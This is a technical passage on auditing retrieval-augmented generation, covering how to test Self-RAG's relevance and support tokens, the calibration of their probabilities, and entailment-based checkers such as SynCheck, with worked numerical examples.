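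Shortening the passages, which many systems do to save money, appears to harm citations in particular. In *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Li and colleagues gave Self-RAG compressed or truncated passages on ASQA and found that citation grounding deteriorated more sharply than answer quality. The same experiment could test the support tokens with little extra work. If the share of sentences labelled "fully supported" stayed the same while citation recall fell below it, each further percentage-point drop in recall would raise the lower limit on false endorsements by one point.

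## How to check relevance tokens

Citation scores test whether a passage supports the sentence that cites it, but not whether the passage is relevant to the request. The relevance token therefore needs its own test. The generator emits this token before writing the sentence, so a mistake can affect the whole sentence.

How strongly the token affects the answer depends on the system. Self-RAG still writes a sentence after "irrelevant", and Asai and colleagues treat the token as a warning that the answer may not be grounded in the passage. Two systems that answer questions about pictures are stricter. In *mR²AG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the model stops writing as soon as it labels a paragraph "irrelevant". *Augmenting Multimodal LLMs with Self-Reflective Tokens for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues, 2024) describes ReflectiVA, which labels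 every retrieved passage and answers only from those labeled relevant. In all three systems, the user may never see a good passage that the model wrongly rejected, so the auditor needs a log of everything the retriever returned.

### Three meanings of "relevant"

A passage may match the topic of the request, help answer it, or contain the answer. In an invented example, a user asks what year the Alder Bridge opened, and the correct answer is 1934.

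| Passage | On the topic | Useful | Contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Alder Bridge is a steel arch with a span of 210 metres. | yes | no | no |
| 2. Builders began the Alder Bridge in 1931 and finished three years later. | yes | yes | no |
| 3. The mayor opened the Alder Bridge to traffic in May 1934. | yes | yes | yes |

A model that labels all three "relevant" has a token accuracy of 100% under the first definition, 67% under the second and 33% under the third. The first definition is the least helpful to a reader, because a model given only passage 1 must take the year from memory or guess.

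Self-RAG formally uses the second definition, "useful information". But in the paper's overview figure, Asai and colleagues call a passage irrelevant because it gives no direct evidence, which is closer to the third definition. The multimodal systems use the third. For ReflectiVA, GPT-4 judged whether a passage could answer the question, and for mR²AG, a relevant paragraph is one that serves as evidence for the answer.

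*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) came closest to the first definition. Its system, CRAG, uses a separate evaluator, a T5 model with 0.77 billion parameters, to score each passage against the question, rather than a relevance token. To train the evaluator, Yan, Gu and colleagues took relevant examples from the Wikipedia page of the question's subject, and they concede that such passages, which could easily include Passage 1, are "not 100% relevant".

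The knowledge-graph system ARG, by Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind mR²AG), has a labelling prompt whose middle value, "partially relevant", is for a link that doesn't answer the query but may point to the answer. That description fits passage 2. However, ARG discards only items labelled "unrelevant". Asked where the Florida Panthers play, it labelled one arena fully relevant and another partially relevant, and gave both as the answer. An auditor who needs a yes or a no should therefore count "partially relevant" as a yes when checking what ARG lets through.

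### Reference labels and their errors

Human judgement is the most direct reference, but only if the annotators share a definition of relevance. In the printed notes on Self-RAG's human check, the passage on an astronomy book counts as relevant because it includes the genre the user had asked for. The passage on Sergei Bodrov counts as "highly relevant" although it lacks two of the facts in the answer. Both verdicts are reasonable, since a request for a biography has no single answer that a passage could contain, but an accuracy figure that pools them mixes two definitions. Annotators who already know the answer may also read it into a passage that only hints at it.

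Matching the answer string takes much less work. Software marks a passage relevant if the reference answer appears in it. This method would reject passage 2 and accept a passage about a tram strike in 1934. Coincidental matches are most likely when the answer is a common word, such as a country or an occupation. For mR²AG, Zhang, Zhang and their co-workers filtered the training data so that the answer appeared only in evidence paragraphs. This made the labels cleaner, but the model was not trained to reject paragraphs that contained the answer by coincidence.

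A larger model can supply the labels instead. Both multimodal teams showed GPT-4 the correct answer when they had it label training passages. GPT-4 therefore only had to recognise that a passage fits a known answer, which is easier than the task the trained model faces. It may accept a passage that wouldn't have let a reader work out the answer.

The last option is to run the generator with and without the passage and see whether the answer improves. This measures usefulness directly, but even a perfect passage makes no difference if the model already knows the answer. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, reran CRAG with the original evaluator and a different generator, Phi-3-mini. The evaluator rejected every passage for some questions about countries, and the generator still answered 73% of those questions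 correctly from memory. An auditor who looked only at the final answers would have thought many of the rejected passages were good.

A relevant passage can also make an answer worse. In one failure shown in the mR²AG paper, the retriever found the right subject, but the model answered wrongly because the text mentioned "a suspended span of 564 feet". This passage would be labeled irrelevant if the label were based on whether the passage improves the answer. Such labels also depend on the generator, so the auditor has to collect them again whenever the developer changes models.

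For factual questions, the best compromise is to have people record whether each passage is about the right subject and, separately, whether it contains the answer. The auditor can then score the token under the first and third definitions without a second round of annotation. Usefulness requires a third judgment, which is the one to collect for open-ended requests.

### Similar names and false endorsements

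The typical relevance error is accepting a passage about something with a similar name, which is an error under all three definitions. Suppose the retriever returns a passage saying that the Alder Street Bridge, in another city, opened in 1928, and the generator labels it "relevant". The generator may then write that the Alder Street Bridge opened in 1928, which is supported by the passage but doesn't answer the question. It is more likely to write that the Alder Bridge opened in 1928, because the user asked about that bridge. This sentence matches the passage except for the name, and the generator has already treated the two bridges as one, so it will probably also emit "fully supported". The two wrong tokens on *The Lie* fit this pattern.

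Self-RAG's training may strengthen the link between the relevance and support tokens. Its selection rule favoured passages with positive labels for both, so a generator could learn to rely on its own earlier "relevant" token when it predicts support.

An invented audit of 1,000 segments, all labelled "relevant" and "fully supported", shows what this does to the error rate:

| | Segments | False endorsements |
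|---|---|---|
| "Relevant" is correct | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| "Relevant" is wrong | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 105 (10.5%) |

A tenth of the passages account for more than half of the false endorsements. If the errors were independent, both tokens would be wrong on about 10 segments (10% × 10.5% of 1,000), but both are wrong on 60. A reader who treats two favourable tokens as independent checks will be far too confident. An auditor should report the false-endorsement rate separately for correct and incorrect relevance tokens, as in the table.

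That comparison can't show whether a wrong relevance token causes the support error, because a confusing passage could cause both errors. A researcher can test this by keeping the passage and the sentence fixed, inserting "relevant" in one run and "irrelevant" in another, and comparing the probabilities of "fully supported". Wu and colleagues fixed the token at "relevant", so their AUROC figures don't include errors that a mistaken relevance token might cause.

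Yalavarthi's analysis of the CRAG evaluator suggests why names cause problems. It used SHAP, which estimates how much each word raises or lowers a model's score. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, paired with his Wikipedia article, "Henry" raised the score most. When the passage was about mitochondria, the same word lowered it. Yalavarthi concludes that the evaluator mainly matches names and relies less on meaning. A checker that works this way would tend to accept a passage about a different Henry Feilden. But the analysis covers only nine cases, and a passage on mitochondria is much easier to reject than one about a namesake.

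### Measured accuracy

These figures come from different tasks and definitions, so they don't rank the systems.

| Judge | Material | Reference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG's T5 evaluator | all passages retrieved for a PopQA question | overall retrieval quality | 84.3% |
| ChatGPT, three prompts | the same | the same | 58.0% to 64.7% |
| mR²AG's relevance token | Encyclopedic-VQA, two question types | annotated evidence sections | 93.9% and 94.9% |
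| mR²AG's relevance token | InfoSeek | GPT-4 labels | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, labelling data for ARG | relations and entities, 30 questions | human judgement | 82% and 93% |

Encyclopedic-VQA and InfoSeek are sets of questions about pictures that require encyclopedic knowledge.

Yan and colleagues' evaluator beat the best ChatGPT prompt by almost 20 points. Part of this lead may come from how a good passage was defined, because the evaluator had learned the definition from PopQA's own subject pages, while ChatGPT had only a prompt. ChatGPT scored 58.0% with a plain prompt, 62.4% when asked to reason first and 64.7% when given examples, so some of its errors may have come from prompts that didn't make the definition clear. The comparison dates from early 2024 and isn't a guide to current models.

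The 84.3% is the evaluator's accuracy on the whole set of passages retrieved for a question, usually ten. CRAG labels a retrieval "Correct" if at least one passage scores above an upper threshold, "Incorrect" if every passage scores below a lower one, and "Ambiguous" otherwise. The evaluator can therefore give the set the right label by scoring the wrong passage highly. A relevance token applies to a single passage, and the evaluator's accuracy on single passages could be higher or lower than 84.3%.

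In Yalavarthi's rerun on 1,385 PopQA questions, the evaluator labelled 754 retrievals "Correct", and the generator answered 78.1% of those questions correctly. For questions about religion, "Correct" was the most common label, but the generator answered only two of 40 (5%) correctly. Yalavarthi attributes this to passages that were on the right subject but didn't contain the answer, an error one would expect from an evaluator trained on subject pages. String matching may also have rejected some good answers, and 40 questions from a single run is a small sample. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that seldom name a person, the evaluator labelled 88.3% of retrievals "Ambiguous", so an evaluator trained on one type of question may be of little use on another.

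The mR²AG figures are the most direct in the table, because they measure the accuracy of a generator's own relevance token. But high accuracy is easy to reach, because most retrieved paragraphs are irrelevant. On InfoSeek, the model processes about 39 paragraphs per question. If only one contained the evidence, a program that always answered "irrelevant" would be right 97% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the token. The token beats that program only if more than 8.3% of the paragraphs, or about three per question, are relevant.

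Most "relevant" tokens can be wrong even when accuracy is high. At 91.7% accuracy on 39 paragraphs per question, the model makes about three errors per question. If it finds the one relevant paragraph and all its errors are irrelevant paragraphs marked "relevant", only about one "relevant" token in four is correct. The true proportion depends on how many paragraphs GPT-4 labelled relevant, so that count should be reported with the accuracy. It would be better still to report the precision of "relevant" and the share of relevant paragraphs found.

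ARG's figures describe the labels it learned from, not the tokens it emits. GPT-4o-mini's judgements matched people's more often on entities (93%) than on relations (82%), perhaps because relation names in a knowledge graph are terse codes. If the 82% is a simple proportion of 30 judgements, its 95% interval is about 65% to 92%. Removing the relevance score from ARG's ranking lowered its accuracy on WebQSP, a set of knowledge-graph questions, from 83.9% to 82.4%. Also removing the score for the logic of the path lowered accuracy to 80.9%, so each score partly compensates when the other is removed.

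For ReflectiVA, the evidence is the accuracy of its answers:

| How ReflectiVA chose passages | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance tokens | 35.5% | 40.1% |
| Top two passages from a standard retriever | 29.3% | 29.9% |
| Two random passages from each of five articles | 23.6% | 31.4% |

The relevance tokens added 6 points on one dataset and 10 on the other compared with the retriever's choice, which is a substantial gain. Cocchi and colleagues emphasise the drop to the bottom row, but that row uses random passages, which are a weak alternative.

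Another of their experiments suggests that the model marks some useless passages as relevant. On InfoSeek, raising the number of retrieved articles from five to 20 increased the chance of finding the right article from 77.6% to 86.4%, but answer accuracy fell from 40.1% to 30.9%. With perfect relevance tokens, extra articles should do little harm, because the model would discard the useless passages. Some of the loss could come from longer inputs, but false "relevant" tokens are a likely cause. On Encyclopedic-VQA, accuracy barely changed.

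### Testing Self-RAG's token with distractors

Self-RAG's relevance tokens agreed with annotators 95% of the time on PopQA, and its critic agreed with GPT-4 on relevance 80.2% of the time. Both figures come from its developers, and neither test used passages chosen to mislead, so they can't replace an independent test with distractors.

Yan and colleagues imitated a poor retriever by randomly removing good passages from those retrieved for Self-RAG on PopQA. Self-RAG's answers became less accurate as retrieval got worse. But this would happen even with perfect relevance tokens, because the model knows little about PopQA's obscure subjects and can't answer from memory. A test of the tokens has to count the relevance labels rather than measure the accuracy of the answers.

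ReflectiVA's training data is a good template for a test set. For each question, Cocchi and colleagues combined a passage that contains the answer, a passage from the same article that doesn't, and a passage from a different article. An auditor could add a fourth passage, about a similarly named person, place or work, and record how often Self-RAG labels each type "relevant".

The auditor should keep the four rates separate. Accepting a namesake passage is always an error, but accepting the second type of passage is an error only if "relevant" means more than on-topic. If the model falsely accepted 20 of 100 namesake passages, the 95% interval for the error rate would be about 13% to 29%. The auditor should also save the sentence and support token that follow each false acceptance, to measure how often a wrong "relevant" leads to a false endorsement.

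## Whether token probabilities can be read as confidence

The generator assigns a probability to every support token, which a developer might show to users. If users see "92% supported", they will expect about 92 of every 100 such sentences to be fully supported. A score is calibrated if it meets this expectation at every level. Calibration is separate from ranking, which AUROC measures, so a score can be good at one and bad at the other.

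Self-RAG's support score, s(IsSup), is the wrong number to show as confidence because it gives half credit for "partially supported". A sentence with a probability of 0.6 for "fully supported" and 0.4 for "partially supported" scores 0.8, but even if both probabilities are accurate, only 60% of such sentences are fully supported. The total score used to rank candidates can reach 3.5 with default weights, so it isn't a probability. The probability of "fully supported", divided by the total probability of all three support values, is the number worth testing.

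### Ranking and calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An auditor sorts the segments into bins by score, compares the mean score in each bin with the share of segments that are actually supported, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (segments in bin / all segments) × |share supported − mean score|

An invented example with 200 segments and three bins:

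| Score | Segments | Mean score | Supported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 20 | 0.30 | 8 (40%) | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 40 | 0.70 | 24 (60%) | 0.10 |
| above 0.8 | 140 | 0.95 | 112 (80%) | 0.15 |

ECE = (20 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.10 + 140 × 0.15) / 200 = 0.135

The score is too low in the bottom bin and too high in the other two. Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show the direction of each gap, so an auditor should report the bins as well as the ECE.

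If segments are ranked only by their bin, the AUROC is about 0.65. Changing the three mean scores to 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.65, because the order of the segments would stay the same. A program that gave every segment a score of 0.72, the overall share of segments that are supported, would also have an ECE of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5. A low ECE is therefore not evidence that a score separates supported segments from unsupported ones.

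Two sets of scores can be about equally good at separating correct decisions from incorrect ones, yet differ in how closely they match actual accuracy. Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, treated the scores of two rerankers, which reorder retrieved passages by relevance, as confidence that a decision based on the chosen passage would be correct. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one article, the two had almost the same AUROC (0.607 and 0.606), but one had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.477 and the other 0.248.

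### How training could make the tokens overconfident

Next-token training doesn't have to produce overconfidence. It rewards the generator for the log-probability it gives to the label in the training text, and, as Jang and colleagues point out, the true probability maximises a logarithmic score. With enough data, the probability of "fully supported" should approach the frequency of that label among similar training sentences. But that frequency reflects how often the critic wrote the label, which may differ from how often the passage supported the sentence.

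The labels are also single categories with no probabilities attached. Suppose the critic gives "fully supported" a probability of 0.7 for each of 1,000 similar sentences, and 700 of them really are supported. If the critic always outputs its most probable label, all 1,000 enter the training data as "fully supported", and the generator learns a probability close to 1. GPT-4's labels were less affected because Asai and colleagues sampled them at a temperature of 1, so GPT-4's uncertainty appeared as a mixture of labels across similar examples. The information about uncertainty was probably lost when the critic labelled the generator's training data. Training the generator for three passes over the same examples may have pushed its probabilities even closer to 0 or 1, as a model can partly memorise labels it sees repeatedly.

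Jang and colleagues trained their own confidence model on soft labels. For each passage, they sampled ten decisions and used the share that were correct as the label, so a borderline passage could have a label of 0.6.

The surplus of favourable labels in Self-RAG's training data adds a second upward push. Suppose 85% of the support labels in training are favourable, but only 60% of sentences are supported in real use. A generator that has learned the higher rate overstates the odds of support by a constant factor:

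(0.85 / 0.15) / (0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 3.8

A sentence that should get a 50% probability of being supported would get about 79% (odds of 3.8 to 1), and one that should get 90% would get 97%. This error doesn't change the order of the sentences, so it doesn't change AUROC.

The third cause is that the generator uses the same weights to produce a sentence and to assess it, so one misreading can affect both. The generator would then be most confident in the errors that a careful second reader would catch.

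### Keeping the best of five candidates

Decoding can add overconfidence even if training adds none. Suppose the generator wrongly labels 20% of unsupported segments "fully supported". The retriever returns five passages, none of which contains what the user asked for, and the generator writes five unsupported candidates. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one candidate gets a false endorsement is:

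1 − (1 − 0.20)^5 ≈ 67%

The software doesn't always choose the candidate with the false label, because it also considers relevance, usefulness and the likelihood of the text. But it favours candidates with high support scores, so the sentence the user sees is more likely than a random candidate to have a false label. For biographies and open-domain questions, Asai and colleagues added five passages from a web search. With ten independent candidates, the chance that at least one has a false label would be 89%.

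Independence is unrealistic. The passages all answer the same query and one model reads all of them. If the retriever returns five passages about the same namesake, the generator may well make the same mistake five times. Correlated errors of this kind make the extra candidates less dangerous, since they mostly repeat a mistake that one candidate would have made anyway:

| How the errors are related | At least one false endorsement in five |
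|---|---|
| Independent, 20% each | 67% |
| 65% each on a quarter of requests, 5% each on the rest | 42% |
| The same error on all five or on none | 20% |

All three rows have an average error rate of 20% per candidate. No one seems to have measured how correlated the errors of Self-RAG's support tokens are, but anyone with the model could do so by labelling all five candidates for a few hundred requests.

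The effect on a user depends on how often retrieval fails. Suppose that retrieval finds good passages for 80 of 100 requests, every candidate for those 80 is supported, and the generator labels 90% of them "fully supported". For the other 20 requests, every candidate is unsupported and the false-endorsement rate is 20%. With one candidate per request, the user sees 72 correct endorsements and 4 false ones, so 5% of endorsements are false. With five independent candidates per request, and software that always selects an endorsed one if it exists, the user sees 80 correct endorsements and about 13 false ones, so 14% are false. With the clustered errors in the middle row of the table, about 9% are false. Extra candidates add few correct endorsements because most requests with good passages already had an endorsed answer.

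Selection would do no harm if the probabilities were accurate for each request and the errors were independent, because all five candidates would then get low scores when the passages lack the answer. If the probabilities are accurate only on average over all requests, selection can favor candidates with inflated scores. An auditor who checks randomly chosen candidates may therefore find good calibration even though the sentences that reach users have inflated scores.

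### When a model judges its own output

A study of knowledge graphs suggests how large the inflation can be. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, built a system that fills in missing links from retrieved text. A language model proposes each link and judges whether the text entails it, and the system rejects any link the model labels unsupported. DeepSeek-V3, in this role, judged 33.7% of the accepted links to be strictly entailed by their passages. A different model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged only 14.13% of the same links to be strictly entailed.

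Qwen is unlikely to be simply the stricter judge, because it was the more lenient of the two models when it did the completing. Neither model is a human reference, so 14.13% isn't necessarily the true rate. The two models also agreed only moderately over 1,314 verdicts (kappa 0.554).

Kang and colleagues attribute the gap to models' bias when judging their own output, but another of their results suggests a more specific cause. Qwen showed no leniency towards links from a rival method, GoG, even though Qwen had generated those too. GoG accepts every link it generates, whereas Kang and colleagues' system had already filtered its links by Qwen's own judgement. A model that approves a link by mistake will probably approve it again when asked a second time, so the filter collects the model's own false positives. Alternatively, GoG's links may have left little room for leniency, since the independent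 judge found only 2% to 3% of them entailed.

Self-RAG's generator also judges its own sentences, and the software uses those judgements to select among them. The gap was measured on prompted verdicts about links in a graph, so its size may differ in Self-RAG, which is trained to emit tokens that judge sentences.

### Direct evidence on reflection tokens

No calibration curve for a support or relevance token appears to have been published. The 2023 human check of Self-RAG reports how often annotators agreed with the tokens, but not how agreement varied with token probability. Wu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.66 on average for the support token, but AUROC measures only how well the probabilities rank outputs. A developer can use the probabilities to decide which sentences to check first, but has no published basis for presenting them as percentage confidence.

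Asai and colleagues' use of the Retrieve token is consistent with this. They lowered the search threshold from its default of 0.2 to 0 for the citation benchmark, so they treat the probability as a control to adjust rather than an estimate of how often a search is needed. When they raised the threshold, the model retrieved less often, which reduced accuracy more on PopQA than on the public-health claims in PubHealth, so a threshold that works on one kind of question may not suit another.

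The only calibration figures found for any Self-RAG reflection token are for usefulness. Jang and colleagues ran a 7B Self-RAG model on two question sets and used its usefulness score as confidence. A language model in the role of the user made a decision based on the output, and GPT-4o-mini checked whether the decision was correct.

| Question set | Correct decisions | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
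| Natural Questions | 36.2% | 0.484 | 0.522 |
| WebQA | 39.7% | 0.519 | 0.478 |

The score's AUROC is at chance level on both sets. If the score was too high in every bin, it averaged about 0.88 on each set, although fewer than 40% of the decisions were correct. Jang and colleagues' own confidence model had an ECE of 0.258 and 0.217 on the same sets, so the task is hard even for a model trained to do it.

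The usefulness token was a strange choice for this test, however, because it doesn't measure factual accuracy. Its score also runs from −1 to 1, so the calibration error depends on how one converts it to a probability. The result is a good reason not to present usefulness as confidence, but it is weak evidence about the support token, whose definition at least matches what a reader wants to know.

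### Evidence from prompted self-ratings

There is much more evidence on ordinary models prompted to rate their own answers. These models were not trained to use reflection tokens, and most of the studies compare confidence with whether the answer is correct rather than whether a passage supports it. The studies can show whether language models tend to be overconfident when assessing themselves, but they can't be used to estimate Self-RAG's error rate.

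The nearest equivalent to a support token comes from *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection* (2024). The paper takes the probability of the word "True", as a share of the combined probability of "True" and "False", from Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from the same family as Self-RAG. The average calibration error on biographies was 0.48, even after a standard correction to soften the probabilities. When the model was asked to state a probability instead, the error fell to 0.30. For Mistral 7B, the two methods were about equal, at 0.29 and 0.28. Reading the probability directly from the model is therefore not necessarily more accurate than asking for a number.

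Retrieval doesn't fix poor calibration. *NOVA* (2026) tested the confidence that four models stated when they answered from retrieved passages, and the average ECE exceeded 0.4 for every model. The worst, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, reached 0.542. In a test by Jang and colleagues, giving Llama 3.1 8B a retrieved document made its answers more accurate but also increased its ECE. Apparently, a passage on the right subject can raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy. This is a concern for "supported" and "relevant" tokens, whose probabilities depend on reading such a passage.

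Two other studies report both ranking and calibration. *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues, 2025) prompted a model to rate conversations and give a probability for every possible rating, then added an instruction to reconsider each judgement before giving a final figure. *HalluScan* compared several ways of detecting wrong answers from four small models.

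| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Bodhwani and colleagues, without reflection | 0.591 | 0.169 |
| Bodhwani and colleagues, with reflection | 0.697 | 0.301 |
| *HalluScan*, self-evaluation | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| *HalluScan*, NLI | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| *HalluScan*, semantic entropy | 0.527 | 0.083 |

In the first study, reflection improved the ranking but made the calibration much worse. With a simpler prompt on the same conversations, however, reflection had an ECE of 0.080, slightly better than the 0.101 from the model's token probabilities. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute reflection's low ECE partly to an imbalance in the ratings.

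Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers to the same question. In *HalluScan*, it had by far the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but ranked answers only slightly better than chance. About 56% of the answers were wrong, so always predicting a 56% chance of error would have given an even lower ECE.

### What HalluScan's self-evaluation result means

Self-evaluation beat the NLI model in *HalluScan*, whereas Wu and colleagues found that entailment models do much better than the support token, perhaps because the two studies judged different things. *HalluScan* counted an answer as wrong if it didn't match the dataset's answers, regardless of what any passage said. An NLI model could therefore be marked wrong for correctly finding that a passage entails a false answer. A model rating its own answer can also use world knowledge, which a support judge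 is supposed to ignore.

The questions didn't test retrieval either. Fifty came from TruthfulQA and fifty from ARC-Challenge, neither of which normally supplies a passage. The other fifty came from Natural Questions, where self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.555. That is too low to be of much use, though the NLI model's 0.41 was worse than chance. The models had between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, so self-evaluation may work better in larger ones.

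*HalluScan* also leaves unclear what the winning method was. It defines self-evaluation as a prompt in which the model rates each claim from 1 to 10. Later it attributes the method's success to the reliability of "embedding-based similarity measures" and counts five generated responses per question, which sounds more like a comparison of repeated answers. If that is what the software computed, the 0.688 isn't evidence about self-rating. Until someone checks the code, the result is a poor reason to prefer a support token to an NLI model.

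### How to measure a calibration curve

To test whether a system's support probabilities can be read as confidence, an auditor should sample sentences that the system has chosen from its candidates and shown to users. For each sentence, the auditor records the normalised probability of "fully supported" and has people judge, without seeing that probability, whether the evidence strictly entails the sentence.

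Bins of equal width may not work well, because most of the scores could fall into the top one. In *HalluScan*, 74% of the NLI model's scores were between 0.9 and 1.0. Bins with equal numbers of sentences show more detail where the scores are crowded. If 80 of 100 sentences in a bin are supported, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%, so five bins of 100 would give a usable curve. Small bins also inflate expected calibration error (ECE), because random variation in either direction counts as error. In a bin of 100, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.8 would still differ from the observed share of supported sentences by about 0.03 on average.

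A calibration curve measured on one kind of request may be wrong for another. The share of wrong answers in *HalluScan* ranged from 2.5% on the school science questions to 93% on TruthfulQA, so a score adjusted to fit either set would badly mislead someone who used it on the other. For support tokens, the auditor should plot separate curves for short factual answers and long explanations, and repeat the measurement whenever the developer changes the retriever, the number of candidates or the weight on the support score.

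## How to correct or replace the tokens

If an audit shows that the model too often marks unsupported sentences as "supported", a developer can rescale the token's probabilities, check the sentences with another model, or retrain the generator. Rescaling is the cheapest option because it needs a few hundred hand-labelled sentences and adds nothing to the running cost.

### Rescaling the probabilities

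Let p be the normalised probability of "fully supported" and z its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). The developer fits two numbers, a and b, to the labelled sentences by logistic regression:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

A value of a below 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards 50%, and b moves all of them up or down. Temperature scaling, a popular shortcut, fits only a, which isn't enough if the training data contained too many favourable labels. In the earlier example, where the surplus made the odds of support 3.8 times too high, the right correction is a = 1 and b = −log 3.8, or about −1.3. This lowers 79% to 50% and 21% to about 7%. A temperature that lowers the 79% would raise the 21%, which should also fall.

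A developer who only needs a yes-or-no answer can pick a threshold instead, such as the score above which 95% of the labelled sentences are supported. Either way, the labelled sentences should come from the developer's own domain.

Rescaling corrects the probabilities but doesn't change their ranking or the AUROC, as long as a is positive. Wu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.506 for the support token on Llama 2's answers to web-search questions, where 90.7% of the sentences were supported. A perfect correction would give almost every sentence a probability of about 91%, which would be accurate but useless for distinguishing supported sentences from unsupported ones.

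A threshold doesn't help there either. Suppose the software shows "supported" only on the best-scoring half of those sentences. The table estimates how many sentences in that half would be unsupported, assuming scores are normally distributed with equal variance.

| Score used | AUROC on these answers | Unsupported among the best-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| None (random half) | 0.5 | 9.3% |
| Support token | 0.506 | 9.2% |
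| MiniCheck | 0.788 | 2.8% |
| SynCheck | 0.833 | 1.9% |

The one partial exception is fitting a and b separately for different kinds of request. This can improve the overall ranking a little, because the correction then includes how often each kind goes wrong, but it still can't separate good sentences from bad ones within a kind.

Training can also build the correction into a model. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes adapters, which are small sets of added weights, for IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.2 model. One adapter outputs a score for the model's certainty in its answer, in ten steps from 5% to 95%. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, its expected calibration error averaged 0.064, compared with 0.20 for the model without the adapter.

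That is a big improvement, but the percentage predicts whether the answer is correct, not whether the documents support it. It draws on both the documents and the model's own knowledge, so it can be high for a correct answer that the documents don't contain, as Danilevsky and colleagues point out. The same kind of training on entailment labels might give a well-calibrated support probability, but this would help readers only as far as the model can tell supported sentences from unsupported ones.

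### Checking the sentences with an entailment model

If the token ranks sentences badly, the developer needs another source of information, and the cheapest is an entailment model such as AlignScore or MiniCheck. It makes sense to run the model on sentences labelled "fully supported" and on those with no token, such as the one about Sergei Bodrov's guild presidency. Sentences with an unfavourable token already carry a warning.

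In the invented audit of 200 segments, 30 of the 180 favourable tokens were false. An entailment model with an AUROC of 0.80, set to catch 80% of unsupported sentences, also flags about 36% of supported ones. In this audit, it would flag roughly 24 of the 30 false tokens and 54 of the 150 correct ones. Removing the flagged tokens would leave 102, of which 96 would be correct, and precision would rise from 83% to 94%.

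The check flags 78 sentences, most of them fine, and someone has to reread them or the software has to drop them. The estimated gain is also optimistic, because it assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. If the entailment model caught only half of the false "supported" tokens, precision would rise to about 86%, with nearly as many sentences flagged.

### Combining several signals

Wu and colleagues' detector, SynCheck, combines an entailment model with evidence from inside the generator. It collects four kinds of signal for each sentence as the generator produces it.

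| Signal | How SynCheck measures it | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | the lowest and the average probability of the tokens in the sentence | neither the retrieved text nor the model's memory holds the answer |
| Uncertainty | how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens and, on some tasks, a geometric measure of its internal activations | the model is unsure how to use the retrieved text |
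| Influence of the context | how much the next-token probabilities change when the retrieved text is removed | the model is writing from memory |
| Semantic alignment | the AlignScore of the sentence against the retrieved text | the model has misread the text |

Each signal can catch errors that the others miss. For example, a sentence can have a high confidence score and be strongly influenced by the passage but still misstate it, and only the entailment model would detect that error.

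SynCheck uses a small neural network, trained on labelled sentences, to turn the signals into one score. Over the six tasks described earlier, its AUROC averaged 0.831 on Llama's sentences and 0.867 on Mistral's. These averages are far above the support token's, but the better entailment model alone reached 0.803 and 0.844. AlignScore or MiniCheck beat SynCheck in four of the twelve comparisons. When Wu and colleagues combined the same signals by logistic regression instead, the average for Mistral was 0.837, slightly below that of AlignScore alone.

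Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the entailment model. The researchers' own test supports this, since removing semantic alignment lowered the score the most, while removing the influence of the context lowered it by 0.02 to 0.03. For many developers, an entailment model alone will be good enough.

SynCheck also needs token probabilities and activations, which providers of hosted models often withhold. Wu and colleagues worked around this by having Llama 2 7B read the other model's text and supply these signals. The average AUROC was 0.821 on sentences by Llama 2 13B, 0.805 on those by Llama 2 70B and 0.855 on those by Mistral, so the method loses little performance. A developer using Self-RAG could add the support token's probability as another input and use the labelled data to test whether it helps.

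### Using the detector while the model writes

Wu and colleagues also used SynCheck to change the answer during generation, with a method called faithfulness-oriented decoding:

1. The model writes normally, and SynCheck scores each sentence.
2. At the first sentence with a score below 0.7, the software deletes that sentence and goes back to the one before.
3. From there it samples six continuations at each step, spread over at most two partial answers, and discards any new sentence that scores below 0.85.
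4. It keeps the two partial answers with the best average score and repeats, until one of them is complete or no continuation passes.

To measure the effect, an automatic checker split each answer into short, self-contained statements (propositions) and compared them with the retrieved text. Faithfulness is the share of propositions that passed this check. The table gives averages over the six tasks.

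| Method | Llama: faithfulness | Llama: propositions per answer | Mistral: faithfulness | Mistral: propositions per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.607 | 9.8 | 0.619 | 9.7 |
| Refuse to answer if any sentence scores low | 0.613 | 3.7 | 0.633 | 4.8 |
| Sample six whole answers, keep the best | 0.604 | 11.0 | 0.599 | 10.6 |
| Stop before the first weak sentence | 0.680 | 5.3 | 0.688 | 5.2 |
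| Full method | 0.697 | 6.3 | 0.668 | 8.1 |

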